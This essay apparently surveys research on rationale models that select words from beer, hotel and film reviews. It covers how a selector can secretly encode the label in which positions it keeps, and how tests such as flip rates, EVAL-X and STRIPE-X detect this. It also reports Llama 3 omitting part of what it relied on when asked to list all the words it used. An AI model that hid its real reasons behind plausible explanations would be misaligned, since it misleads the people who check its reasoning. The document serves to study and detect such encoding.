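Ordinary training often goes well, at least by the usual measures. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, RNP kept 10% of the words in full beer reviews and reached a precision of 86.1% on appearance, compared with 17.8% for random words. The paper chose all settings by accuracy on the development set, without using the human annotations, so it did not select the rationales that best matched them. When the model predicted the numerical rating instead of a class, precision rose to 90.1%, perhaps because a rating gives the selector finer feedback.

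Full reviews make the task fairly easy. Most reviewers cover each aspect in a single sentence with a clear verdict, so a selector can find that sentence by its topic and doesn't need to identify more precisely which words matter. The colour words appeared in reviews where every sentence was about appearance, so the selector couldn't use topic to choose between sentences.

Results also vary a good deal with the settings. For aroma, plain RNP scores 63.7% in the table above when it keeps 10% of the tokens and 49.8% when it keeps 20%. Doubling the amount of text kept raised the share of marked words it selected only from 52.4% to 58.1%. Nearly all the additional tokens were irrelevant, and nobody has checked whether the selector's choice of them depended on the label.

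A high F1 does not settle that question either, since a selector can use one token for a code and choose the rest well. The good runs do rule out the kind of collapse that followed the planted first-token code. RNP with a GRU and filtered reviews usually avoids that collapse on its own.

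## Why does the rationale then fail as an explanation?

Lei and colleagues introduced rationales as "interpretable justifications" for a model's predictions. A positional code defeats that purpose, even though the model still works exactly as its design promises. To see why, write the selector $g$ and the predictor $f$ as a single function:

$$\hat{Y} = f\big(g(X) \odot X\big)$$

The exclusion guarantee holds for the predictor's input, but it does not cover the mask $g(X)$, which depends on the complete review. If the predictor checks only whether the first slot is filled, the formula shrinks to

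$$\hat{Y} = \varphi\big(g_1(X)\big)$$

where $g_1(X)$ is the selector's decision about the first token and $\varphi$ translates it into a label. This is an ordinary neural classifier that reads the full text, and it is just as hard to understand as one that shows no rationale. The kept phrases have no influence on $\varphi$, but a reader sees them next to the label and takes them to be the reason for it.

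A dropped input can even decide the outcome alone. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) describe a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector can keep the temperature on cold days and replace it with zero on warm ones, and the predictor learns that zero means warm. The explanation for a warm day therefore omits the temperature, the only input that mattered. They prove that the usual training loss can favour such omissions, and in their experiments the error rate was often close to the minimum that their theory predicts. Their data were mostly tables of numbers, but the empty first slot of a negative review works the same way.

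### A good rationale with a code inside

A code does not have to make the rationale look odd. Take this invented review, which is positive about the palate:

> This pours a clear gold with a big white head. Smells of grass and lemon. The body is full and creamy with soft carbonation. I would buy it again.

Suppose annotators marked the third sentence, which has ten tokens including the full stop. The selector keeps all ten, plus "This" because it has classified the review as positive. Precision is 10/11, recall is 100%, and rationale F1 is about 95%. In a negative review that describes a "thin and watery" body, the selector keeps only the sentence about the body and scores 100%. The signal there is the absence of "This", so even a careful reader would find nothing strange in the rationale.

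Suppose the predictor uses only the first slot. Changing "full and creamy" to "thin and watery" in the rationale, with the mask unchanged, leaves the label positive, while blanking out "This" turns it negative. Most people, however, would edit the review itself and rerun the whole model. The selector would then read the new words and probably drop "This", which would turn the label negative, the same result as in a model whose predictor reads the words. The edit shows that the words about the body affect the model's label, but not that the predictor used them. The selector may also have relied partly on "I would buy it again", which the rationale does not show.

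Rationale F1 cannot detect any of this because it does not involve the predictor. Replacing the predictor with one that ignores every word would leave the score unchanged.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that one of the standard remedies can hide the selector's signal. The remedy adds a second predictor that reads the dropped words, which pushes the selector to move all the evidence into the rationale. The selector can do this and still add its signal, which is harder to notice in a longer rationale. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not report a trained model that behaves this way. Plain RNP is less likely to produce this result, because when the signal is reliable, training does little to push the selector toward the right sentence.

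### What people take the kept words to mean

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the failure to a mismatch between how the model works and how people assume it works. People usually read highlighted text either as a summary, chosen before any decision and sufficient to make one, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision already made. The highlight from a select-then-predict model seems to be a summary, but the selector may predict the label itself before selecting the tokens that the predictor reads. In that case, the highlight is neither a neutral summary nor a record of what the selector relied on.

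A Trojan explanation carries information in a way that its reader would not expect. Examples include the positional code and codes in punctuation. A less obvious example relies on a default class. The selector keeps nothing that would support any other class, and the predictor chooses the default by elimination. In a sentiment task, a few neutral words could then mean "negative".

To fix the definition, they propose "aligned faithfulness", which requires that an explanation describe the model's process correctly and that the process match the intent people attribute to it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, by the same two researchers, had required only the first. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that the second requirement applies to an interpretation and not to the raw evidence, which has no meaning until someone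 interprets it. On that view, the mask correctly records which words the selector kept, and the mistake is to claim that those words are the reason for the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for Trojans in trained models. They trained a recurrent network to guess a model's decision from its mask alone. In a second experiment, they predicted the decision from the rationale's length and its counts of capital letters and various punctuation marks. The table shows how often the guesses were right for film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News) and product reviews (Elec). FRESH is a model whose selector and predictor are trained separately, one after the other.

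| Basis for the guess | IMDB | AG News | Elec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Counts from the full text | 51.2% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| RNP, mask only | 69.1% | 41.4% | 60.8% |
| RNP, counts from the rationale | 57.8% | 46.8% | 60.4% |
| FRESH, mask only | 54.2% | 35.4% | 58.4% |
| FRESH, counts from the rationale | 52.5% | 43.3% | 57.7% |

The AG News result for the mask is weaker than it looks. A mask has one entry per token, so it also reveals the length of the text, and simple counts from the full text predict the decision equally well. On IMDB those counts are almost useless, so the 69.1% must come from something else, most likely which positions the selector kept or how many. But reviewers might put praise and complaints in different places, in which case a selector that chose tokens only for their content would also produce different masks for positive and negative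 reviews.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that the experiment does not prove that the predictor uses the signal. Their results also suggest that any code was incomplete, since RNP made 22% more errors on IMDB than a comparable classifier that read the full text. A selector that passed on a good guess in full should have avoided most of those extra errors.

### When the selector has already decided

A selector can also control the decision through words that look reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. In their example, a film reviewer finds the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". Suppose "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and a selector trained to imitate human rationales has learned that people don't give such words as reasons. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but selects "disappointed"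 as the rationale. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label, but a reader would think the model had merely misunderstood "disappointed".

The predictor cannot detect whether the selector has already classified the review. "Disappointed" may be a weak clue in ordinary reviews, since people also write "not disappointed". But if the selector keeps the word only after classifying a review as negative, the word perfectly predicts the selector's classification. Unlike in a Trojan, the predictor does use the word's meaning, but the rationale doesn't show why the selector chose the word.

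The example depends on training with human marks. Plain RNP is trained without them, so nothing in its training favours a respectable word over "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal partly because rewarding a model for convincing rationales can teach it to conceal a bad reason. They call this an incentive to lie, but their argument doesn't require the model to have any intent, since the training objective alone would produce the behaviour.

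Zheng and colleagues make a more general argument with a model built in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier $c'$ on the full text.
2. Define a selector $s'$ that keeps the first word if $c'$ predicts positive and the first two words if it predicts negative.
3. Train a second classifier $c$ to reproduce the prediction of $c'$ from the kept words.

The result is as accurate as $c'$ and just as opaque. Nobody would accept its rationales, but they would look plausible if $s'$ kept the three most positive words when $c'$ predicts positive and the three most negative when it predicts negative. If $c'$ then wrongly classified a review with ten complaints and three compliments as positive, the reader would see only the three compliments. A single neural network can learn to imitate $c'$ and $s'$ together, and from the outside it then looks like an ordinary selector.

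Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if people also understand how the selector chose it. They compare the rationale to the numbers that an image classifier computes just before its last layer. Those numbers determine the prediction too, and similar images get similar numbers, but nobody calls them an explanation. The comparison is a little harsh, because a person can at least read the words in a rationale and disagree with them. The requirement is also very demanding, since people who fully understood the selector would no longer need much of the remaining explanation.

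### How well people understand the selector

The paper's experiments test a weaker condition, whether people can anticipate what a selector will do. Zheng and colleagues trained two models to classify single sentences from film reviews into five sentiment classes. One used Lei and colleagues' policy gradient, and the other used Bastings and colleagues' continuous weights. They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective in a sentence with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Graduate students checked 100 of these changes and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment. In all 91, they thought the same rationale would still be adequate.

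Counting only the changes that left the model's own prediction the same, the rationale changed in 22.6% of cases for the policy-gradient model and in 33.5% for the other. In the second model, more than 70% of the altered selections involved words other than the one replaced, often five or more words away. (It counted any word with a non-zero weight as kept, so some of these changes may have been tiny.)

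In a user study, participants with machine-learning training saw ten examples of the model's selections before and after such a change. They then tried to tell real pairs of selections from mismatched ones, and got 45 of 80 right. Guessing would give 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the result is consistent with guessing but also with modest understanding. The task was also hard, because someone could know that a selector tends to select emotional adjectives and still fail to predict which noun it will drop.

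These results support the claim that people can't infer a selector's reasons from its choices, but they aren't evidence of a code for the label. A selector that used the first token only to signal its predicted class would keep or drop that token consistently as long as the prediction stayed the same. The study left out every case where the prediction changed, so even a perfect code could look very stable in this test.

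### What the defenders can still claim

The oldest defence of the rationale as an explanation is the exclusion guarantee. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still states that giving the classifier only the rationale ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. The design ensures only that the classifier cannot read the dropped words, and it may have responded to an empty slot instead of the kept words. Storek and colleagues claim more cautiously that the prediction relies solely on the rationale, but that the rationale may not contain a plausible explanation.

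Other defenders accept the problem and constrain the predictor during training. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* adds a second predictor that reads the text through soft attention, and trains the two predictors to agree. Hu and Yu use a guidance module that reads the full text and steers both networks. These additions discourage bad solutions but do not rule out a code. They leave the exclusion guarantee intact because only the original pair makes predictions after training. In one of the harder settings of Hu and Yu's test, which starts from a deliberately broken selector, their model labelled 82.6% of palate reviews correctly with a rationale F1 of 1.1%. Even a high F1 would not have shown what the predictor read. Scores designed to penalise encoding are a better check, although *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed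 encoded explanations that also passed these checks.

Another defence is that the rationale should explain the connection between a text and its label, whatever model is used. Liu and colleagues describe RNP's purpose this way in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. By that standard, the rationale for the invented review succeeds despite the hidden code, because a full and creamy body is a reason for a good palate rating. But without human annotations, we can't tell whether the next review's rationale also succeeds. Accuracy is then the only evidence that RNP has found the right words, and a code makes that evidence worthless.

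Jacovi and Goldberg would give up the claim that the rationale came before the decision. In their alternative, predict-select-verify, a classifier predicts a label from the full text, and a selector then looks for words from which the same classifier predicts the same label. The selector can't influence the original prediction, so it has no reason to signal a label through its selection. The selected words are meant only to support the label and may omit some of what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that a trivial word like "nice" can pass the check. Zheng and colleagues object that a text with most of its words masked is unlike normal input, so the classifier's prediction for it may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg also train their classifier on randomly masked texts, which should reduce that problem.

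The most radical reply is that the model's reasoning may not matter to the user. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only if it lets them check the answer, and that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to this. Their example is a maze. If a program draws a path out, anyone can check it by following the line, no matter how the program found it. They list 29 experimental results from earlier studies. People working with the AI clearly outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone in only five, all of them with explanations that allowed such checking. They sorted the studies themselves, though, presumably knowing the results.

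This defence would justify the rationale of the invented review, since "the body is full and creamy" lets a reader confirm the palate label whether or not the predictor read it. As Fok and Weld acknowledge, it helps much less with sentiment in general. A compliment doesn't prove that a review is positive overall in the way that a path through a maze proves there is a way out, because the selector may have dropped the complaints. A selector that determines the label first and then picks words to support it will make wrong labels look as well supported as right ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) refers to the same danger in its subtitle, which makes an exception for models that are "convincingly wrong".

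Fok and Weld also limit their argument to people deciding individual cases, and leave aside debugging and predicting how a model will behave elsewhere. A developer who wants to know whether the beer model will work on reviews from another website needs to know what the predictor responds to. If it responds to the first slot, a well-chosen sentence about the beer's body will mislead the developer.

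## How can one test whether a predictor reads positions instead of words?

The most direct test is to change one thing in the predictor's input and see whether the predicted label changes. The tester has to bypass the selector, which would otherwise choose a new mask for the edited review. Less direct tests examine the masks, the predictor's behaviour on other text, or how useful the rationale is to a second classifier.

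### Switching the first token on and off

Run the selector once on each test review and store its mask. Then run the predictor twice, once with $m_1 = 1$ and once with $m_1 = 0$, and leave every other entry as the selector set it. The flip rate is the share of the $N$ reviews whose predicted label $\hat{y}$ changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(M_i^{1}) \neq \hat{y}(M_i^{0})\big]$$

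The superscript gives the value of the first mask entry.

Varying the words also helps. In this invented example, the rationale contains either "full and creamy" or "thin and watery" in the same slots, with or without "This" in the first slot. The table shows the probability of a positive label from three predictors.

| First token | Phrase | Predictor that reads words | Predictor that reads the first slot | Predictor that uses both |
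|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | full and creamy | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| dropped | full and creamy | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| kept | thin and watery | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| dropped | thin and watery | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The two middle rows are the informative ones because their slot and words point to different labels. The flip rate is 0% for the word reader and 100% for the slot reader. It is also 0% for the predictor that uses both, even though the first token changes that predictor's probability by about 33 points, so a tester should record probabilities as well as flips.

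A prediction can flip even if the predictor doesn't use a positional code, because switching the first token also adds or removes a word, and that word may carry sentiment, such as "Great" or "Disappointing". One control is to switch a similar word elsewhere in the rationale. Another is to add an empty slot at the start of every review, which moves each word one place to the right. If the predictor checks the first slot, its positive labels would then become negative, but if it reads words, its predictions should hardly change.

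Unfamiliar input is still a problem in this test, though a smaller one than in the others. If the selector used the code perfectly, the predictor's training inputs never included the combinations in the middle rows.

A flip rate of zero is only weak evidence against a positional shortcut, since the selector may signal through a token that wasn't tested, such as the second token or a comma. Several tokens may also carry the same signal, so switching any one of them has no effect. The attack in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* searches over masks, so it doesn't require guessing which tokens carry the signal, but it also exploits genuine praise in mixed reviews.

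### Predicting the label from the mask alone

Another test is to discard the text and train a new classifier on only the zeros and ones of the masks. If this classifier predicts the labels of new reviews better than chance, the masks contain information about the label. Jacovi and Goldberg's search for Trojans in RNP's masks was such a test.

A simpler test compares where the kept tokens lie in each class. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* used such a check because its selector eventually kept the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other. The paper grouped positions into bins and rejected every saved version of the model in which the two classes differed by more than 20% in any bin. This would catch a selector that marks a class by keeping the first token, but could miss one that marks it by a combination of positions. Suppose a selector keeps tokens 1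 and 4 or tokens 2 and 3 in positive reviews, and tokens 1 and 3 or tokens 2 and 4 in negative ones, each pair equally often. Each position is then kept equally often in both classes, but the combination reveals the label.

Success at predicting the class from positions alone is hard to interpret, because informative words may sit in different places in each class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of classifying images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A sensible mask marks the object, so the mask's position reveals the class.

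In their experiment, an image classifier that received only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 85% for the full images. The masks came from methods that score each pixel by its influence on an already trained classifier. No selector and predictor were trained together, so training did not reward encoding the class in the masks, but the masks probably trace the outlines of objects.

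Two controls can test this in text classifiers. The first uses random masks. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) shows that masks chosen independently of content and label carry no class information, so a classifier that still beats chance on random masks for reviews is probably using the length of the text. The second uses the human annotations as masks. If they predict the label as well as the selector's masks do, the natural placement of relevant passages is enough to explain the result. The beer annotations are unsuitable for this control because nearly all of them come from positive reviews, and the 200 annotated hotel reviews per aspect are few to train on.

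The result is easier to interpret when the classifier fails than when it succeeds. If a capable classifier can't predict the label from the masks, a predictor can't get much from the mask alone either. But the label could still be encoded in which punctuation marks are selected, and the mask may not show this. If the classifier succeeds, even perfectly, that shows only that the masks contain a signal, not that the predictor uses it.

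### Giving the predictor the full review

Setting every mask entry to one gives all reviews the same pattern of kept tokens, which removes any code in the mask. A predictor that relies on words should still do reasonably well, because the full review includes the rationale.

Liu and colleagues ran this test on RNP in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment*. Here are the results for positive hotel reviews. Precision is the share of reviews labelled positive that were actually positive, and recall is the share of positive reviews that the predictor labelled positive.

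| Aspect | Share of text in the rationale | Precision on full text | Recall on full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 9.0% | 92.0% | 66.4% |
| Service | 11.6% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Cleanliness | 10.8% | undefined | 0.0% |

If the test set was the 200 annotated reviews per aspect, the service predictor labelled only one review positive when given the full text, and the cleanliness predictor labelled none. That put their accuracy at about 50%, compared with about 80% for location, although they did well on the selected rationales. Liu and colleagues conclude that the service and cleanliness predictors had probably overfitted to peculiarities of the rationales. They also compared five RNP models for the service aspect and found that models with higher accuracy on the full text tended to have higher rationale F1.

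Input length is the main alternative explanation. These predictors had trained on about a tenth of each review and were then given ten times as many words. If a predictor uses max-pooling, as the group's FR models do, extra words tend to raise the maxima and could push every review towards the same label without any code. The location predictor performed fairly well after a similar change, so longer input doesn't always cause a collapse, but it may affect another model more.

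The one-sided answers also do not show whether the predictors read positions or words. If a predictor took a hyphen in the rationale to mean "negative", it would call most full reviews with hyphens negative. Under the first-token code from the planted experiment, it would instead call every full review positive, because every full review contains its first token. If the service and cleanliness predictors used the first slot at all, they took a selected first token to mean "negative".

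Giving the predictor the human-annotated passages would be a fairer test. For service, these cover 11.5% of the text, almost the same share as the rationales, and the selector did not choose them. A predictor that succeeds on these passages but fails on full reviews probably has a problem with length. If it fails on both, the evidence for a code is much stronger.

### Scoring the rationale with an independent predictor

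Instead of testing the original predictor, one can measure how much its rationales help a predictor that never trained with the selector. Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X for this purpose. It is a classifier that trains on inputs from which a coin toss removes each feature, so its training objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)} \big[\log q(Y \mid R \odot X)\big]$$

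The random mask $R$ is independent of the label, so EVAL-X can learn only from the values of the remaining features. If the original predictor does much better than EVAL-X on the same selections, the likely reason is that the selections encode the label.

The table compares the two for three jointly trained models. INVASE is a published method like L2X, and BASE-X is a baseline that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison.

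| Data | Model | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| Handwritten digits | INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Chest X-rays | BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% |

L2X selected one pixel from each digit image, and an accuracy of 11.4% is about what a classifier would get by always guessing the most common digit. About half the X-rays were normal and half showed an enlarged heart, so EVAL-X barely beat chance on them.

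A low score can also mean that EVAL-X is inaccurate on very short selections. In a 100-token review, its training masks usually keep between 40 and 60 tokens, and the chance of keeping 15 or fewer is less than one in a trillion, so EVAL-X would have to score rationales far shorter than any it was trained on. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models for each subset of features and found similar scores, but a 100-token review has far too many subsets for that check. Varying the share of tokens kept during training would help. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one pixel is too little to identify a digit.

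EVAL-X detects partial encoding less reliably. In one of the artificial datasets, the sign of an eleventh number decides which of the first ten determine the label. L2X's explanations included this eleventh number in only 24.3% of cases. Yet L2X's own predictor scored 67.1% and EVAL-X scored 68.4%, so the accuracies did not reveal the omission. Ellinson and colleagues call inputs like the eleventh number switch features and show that they can also leak when the number of classes is unlimited and both branches use the same features.

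### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem without reference to any particular kind of code. For a possible mask $v$, let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chooses exactly that mask and 0 otherwise, and let $x_v$ be the tokens that $v$ would keep. A selector encodes if, for a set of selections $(v, a)$ that occurs with positive probability,

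$$Y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

A selector encodes the label when its choice of tokens provides information about the label beyond what the tokens themselves provide. For example, a selector encodes the label if half of all reviews that open with "This" are positive, but every review from which it keeps only that opening "This" is positive. A selector that always keeps the same positions does not encode the label, because its choice never varies.

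The definition also covers codes that use meaningful words. Puli and colleagues give the example "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great". A selector infers the negative label from "not great" but shows the predictor "terrible". That word seems to justify the label, but it describes the reviewer's day rather than the film.

To measure encoding, they use the average mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the kept tokens:

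$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\, I(E_v; Y \mid x_v = a)$$

This is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts it from the EVAL-X score with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \phi$$

Here the EVAL-X score is the average log-probability of the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. With two equally common labels, a rationale that gives no information about the label scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$.

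A small example of theirs shows why EVAL-X alone isn't enough. Toss three coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the label copies $a$ with 90% reliability, and otherwise it copies $b$ with the same reliability. A selector that shows the relevant one of $a$ and $b$ but hides $c$ encodes the value of $c$. Without $c$, either coin agrees with the label only 70% of the time, but the coin that the selector shows agrees 90% of the time. The EVAL-X score is therefore

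$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.44$$

A selector that always shows $a$ does not encode, but it scores only $-0.61$, so EVAL-X ranks it below the encoded explanation, which scores $-0.44$. The encoding amounts to about 0.10 nats. Penalizing it with $\alpha = 20$, the weight that Puli and colleagues used, lowers the encoded explanation's score to about $-2.5$.

EVAL-X is a weak detector of encoding because it always gives its best possible score to a non-encoding explanation. It can, however, score an encoded explanation above a worse non-encoding one. A strong detector ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoded one.

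The scores were tested on images made of four patches. The colour of one patch determines which of two animal pictures gives the image its label, cat or dog.

| What the selector shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant picture | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same picture | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best fits a label already predicted | −0.41 | −1.30 |
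| The relevant picture without the colour | −0.41 | −0.87 |

EVAL-X already scores the positional code the same as an empty rationale, so this case is easy. STRIPE-X matters more for the last two selections, which show something useful but omit part of what the selector relied on.

They also prompted Llama 3 to classify film reviews and list all the words it had used. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives in the previous sentence. In over 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the second sentence, which was needed to tell which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was $-2.78$. This meets the formal definition of encoding, although there was no second network to read a code.

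STRIPE-X would be hard to use on beer reviews. The same mask rarely occurs twice in long texts, which makes $\phi$ difficult to estimate, and the published experiments used a handful of inputs, four patches or short templates. The weight of 20 also magnifies errors in the estimate of $\phi$. An error of just 0.01 nats can lower the score of the honest choice, always showing the same picture, from $-0.61$ to $-0.81$, below the warning threshold of $-0.69$. The theorem behind STRIPE-X guarantees that a large enough $\alpha$ exists for any given pair of explanations, but not that one value works for all pairs.

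The score also measures only the selection. A selector may encode the label perfectly while the predictor doesn't use the code, so a bad score doesn't prove that the original predictor reads positions.

### Why retraining can hide a code

One common way to evaluate explanations, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), deletes the features that an explanation marks as important and trains a new classifier on the rest. A large drop in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation. But the deleted features leave gaps, and the new classifier can learn to read them. Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information, where $X'$ is the input with gaps:

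$$I(X'; Y) = I(Y; X' \mid M) + I(Y; M) - I(Y; M \mid X')$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining features, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third can offset the second, but it is zero if the classifier can detect exactly where the gaps are. In the experiments, a network could identify pixels with a fixed filler value almost without error. The information in the mask therefore counted in full, which makes a good explanation look worse than it is.

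This strongly affected the rankings of eight explanation methods. The ranking from removing the most important pixels first and the ranking from removing the least important first had a correlation of $-0.01$. When Rong and colleagues filled the gaps with a noisy average of neighbouring pixels, the correlation rose to 0.61. Words can't be averaged this way. A tester could instead fill the gaps with plausible words from a language model, but those words might add sentiment of their own.

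A new predictor trained on the tokens the selector keeps can learn the same positional code, so its high accuracy doesn't show whether the words matter. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that such retraining can give high scores to explanations that encode the label in the locations of removed features.

Puli and colleagues show that ROAR also fails on their coin example. Once the coin the selector chose is removed, the other two carry no information about the label, so the encoded explanation gets a perfect score. On the animal images, ROAR ranked the positional code last, but it gave the other two encoded selections the same score as the best explanation.

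### What accuracy and rationale F1 miss

A positional code can raise accuracy just as well as relevant words can, so a predictor's accuracy is informative only when compared with a second figure. This could be, for example, the accuracy of EVAL-X on the same rationales, or that of the original predictor after every token is moved one place to the right.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues focus on rationale F1 instead, because trivial selections can produce high accuracy. Rationale F1 is reasonable for judging which words a selector finds, but it does not show whether the predictor uses them. The flip rate for the first slot addresses this and needs only one extra predictor run per test review.

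## Which changes to the rationale model prevent the shortcut, and how well do they work?

Joint training keeps a positional code because the code can have as low a loss as a good phrase. A repair can either raise the code's loss or leave it unchanged and make training less likely to settle on the code. Most published repairs target bad rationales in general, so their papers rarely specify which codes the repairs prevent.

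The worked examples below reuse invented figures from the discussion of joint training. Classifying from a code that conveys a prediction based on the whole review is 90% accurate, with a loss of 0.33. Classifying from the best short phrase is 85% accurate, with a loss of 0.42.

### A second predictor for the dropped words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the words that the selector dropped. Write $Z = M \odot X$ for the rationale and $Z^c = (1 - M) \odot X$ for the rest of the review. Each predictor minimises its own average cross-entropy:

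$$L_p = \min_{\theta_p} \mathbb{E}\, H\big(Y, \mathrm{pred}(Z)\big), \qquad L_c = \min_{\theta_c} \mathbb{E}\, H\big(Y, \mathrm{pred}^c(Z^c)\big)$$

The selector minimises

$$L_p + \lambda_g \max\{L_p - L_c + h,\ 0\}$$

plus the usual penalties on length and fragments. The new term is zero once the complement predictor's loss exceeds the main predictor's by at least $h$. (The paper prints a minus sign before both cross-entropies, but its proof needs them to be positive.)

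Under the first-or-last-word code, the complement predictor receives nearly the whole review and does about as well as the main predictor. Both have a loss of about 0.33, so the new term adds $\lambda_g h$ to the total loss. If the selector keeps the phrase instead, $L_p = 0.42$, and $L_c = 0.69$ if the rest of the review contains no information about the label. With $h = 0.2$, the new term is then zero. The code has the higher total loss only if $0.33 + 0.2\lambda_g > 0.42$, which means the weight $\lambda_g$ must be above 0.45.

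The paper's theorem states that any selection satisfying sufficiency, compactness and comprehensiveness minimises the selector's loss, but it doesn't mention such a threshold. The theorem is true but helps only if such a selection exists, and a short phrase from a review rarely carries as much information as the whole review.

Zheng and colleagues objected that a selector could keep a good phrase and add its signal on top. Whether this gets past the complement predictor depends on the format of the dropped text. The paper's definition leaves gaps in that text too, so in the six-token review from earlier, the complement predictor receives one of these:

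$$\text{positive: } [0, x_2, x_3, 0, 0, x_6] \qquad \text{negative: } [x_1, x_2, x_3, 0, 0, x_6]$$

It can check the first slot as easily as the main predictor can. If the code is reliable, $L_c$ falls to about 0.33 and the penalty returns. So this design penalizes a reliable first-token code, even when the code is attached to a good phrase.

The objection still holds for other codes. If an implementation deletes the selected words from the complement and closes the gaps, the complement predictor loses direct access to the first slot. A code in the selected tokens can also go undetected. If the selector adds a comma to positive rationales and a full stop to negative ones, the complement has a similar gap in both cases.

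A weak positional code also goes unpenalized. Suppose the first-token decision matches the label in 75% of reviews, and its errors are independent of the phrase's errors. A main predictor that uses both has a loss of about 0.35, while a complement predictor that reads only the first slot has a loss of 0.56. The difference of 0.21 is just above $h$, so the selector incurs no penalty. The strongest planted code in the skewed-selector test started at about this level.

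The complement predictor helped most when the selector also received a predicted label, which makes it easier for the selector to encode the label in its choice of words. With 10% of the words kept, precision rose from 68.4% to 85.7%, while accuracy fell by about one point. An ordinary RNP selector gained only 0.4 points of precision. On reviews that discuss only appearance, the complement predictor reduced the accuracy achievable from the label-aware selector's dropped words from 85.8% to 73.6%. A predictor given no words scored about 51%, so the selector had moved some of the evidence into the rationale but left much of it in the dropped words.

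Two people also tried to guess the sentiment of these reviews from the dropped words. They said they lacked enough clues in 54.0% of cases, compared with 43.5% for RNP, and they guessed correctly less often (58.0% versus 63.5%). The reviews showed an asterisk for each selected word, so a positional code would have been visible, but nobody reading for sentiment would look for one.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* later reran the method on three beer aspects and found less favourable results, with rationale F1 scores of 68.2%, 66.7% and 50.3%, compared with 72.8%, 65.9% and 51.0% for RNP. Neither paper tested whether a complement predictor removes a code planted in the mask.

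### An opposing selector

Chang and colleagues make a code useless by training another selector to copy it. Their method, CAR, looks for words that support each possible label. For the positive label, one selector $g^f$ picks words from positive reviews, and an opposing selector $g^c$ picks words from negative reviews that could pass as praise. A discriminator $d$ estimates the probability that a rationale came from a positive review. It learns by maximising

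$$p(Y{=}1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(g^f(X)) \mid Y{=}1\big] + p(Y{=}0)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - d(g^c(X))\big) \mid Y{=}0\big]$$

In the experiments, both selectors maximise the discriminator's output on their own rationales:

$$\max_{g^f} \mathbb{E}\big[d(g^f(X)) \mid Y{=}1\big], \qquad \max_{g^c} \mathbb{E}\big[d(g^c(X)) \mid Y{=}0\big]$$

A second group of networks does the same for the negative label.

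Suppose the classes are balanced, $g^f$ keeps a certain word in a share $u$ of the positive reviews, and $g^c$ keeps it in a share $v$ of the negative ones. The best discriminator that sees only this word outputs $u/(u+v)$. Full stops occur in practically every review, so if $g^f$ always keeps one, $g^c$ can too, and the output is 0.5. "Excellent" might occur in 30% of positive reviews but only 5% of negative ones. If $g^f$ keeps it whenever it occurs, the output is at least $0.30/0.35 \approx 0.86$, because $g^c$ can keep it in at most 5% of negative reviews. Training therefore favours words that are more common in one class.

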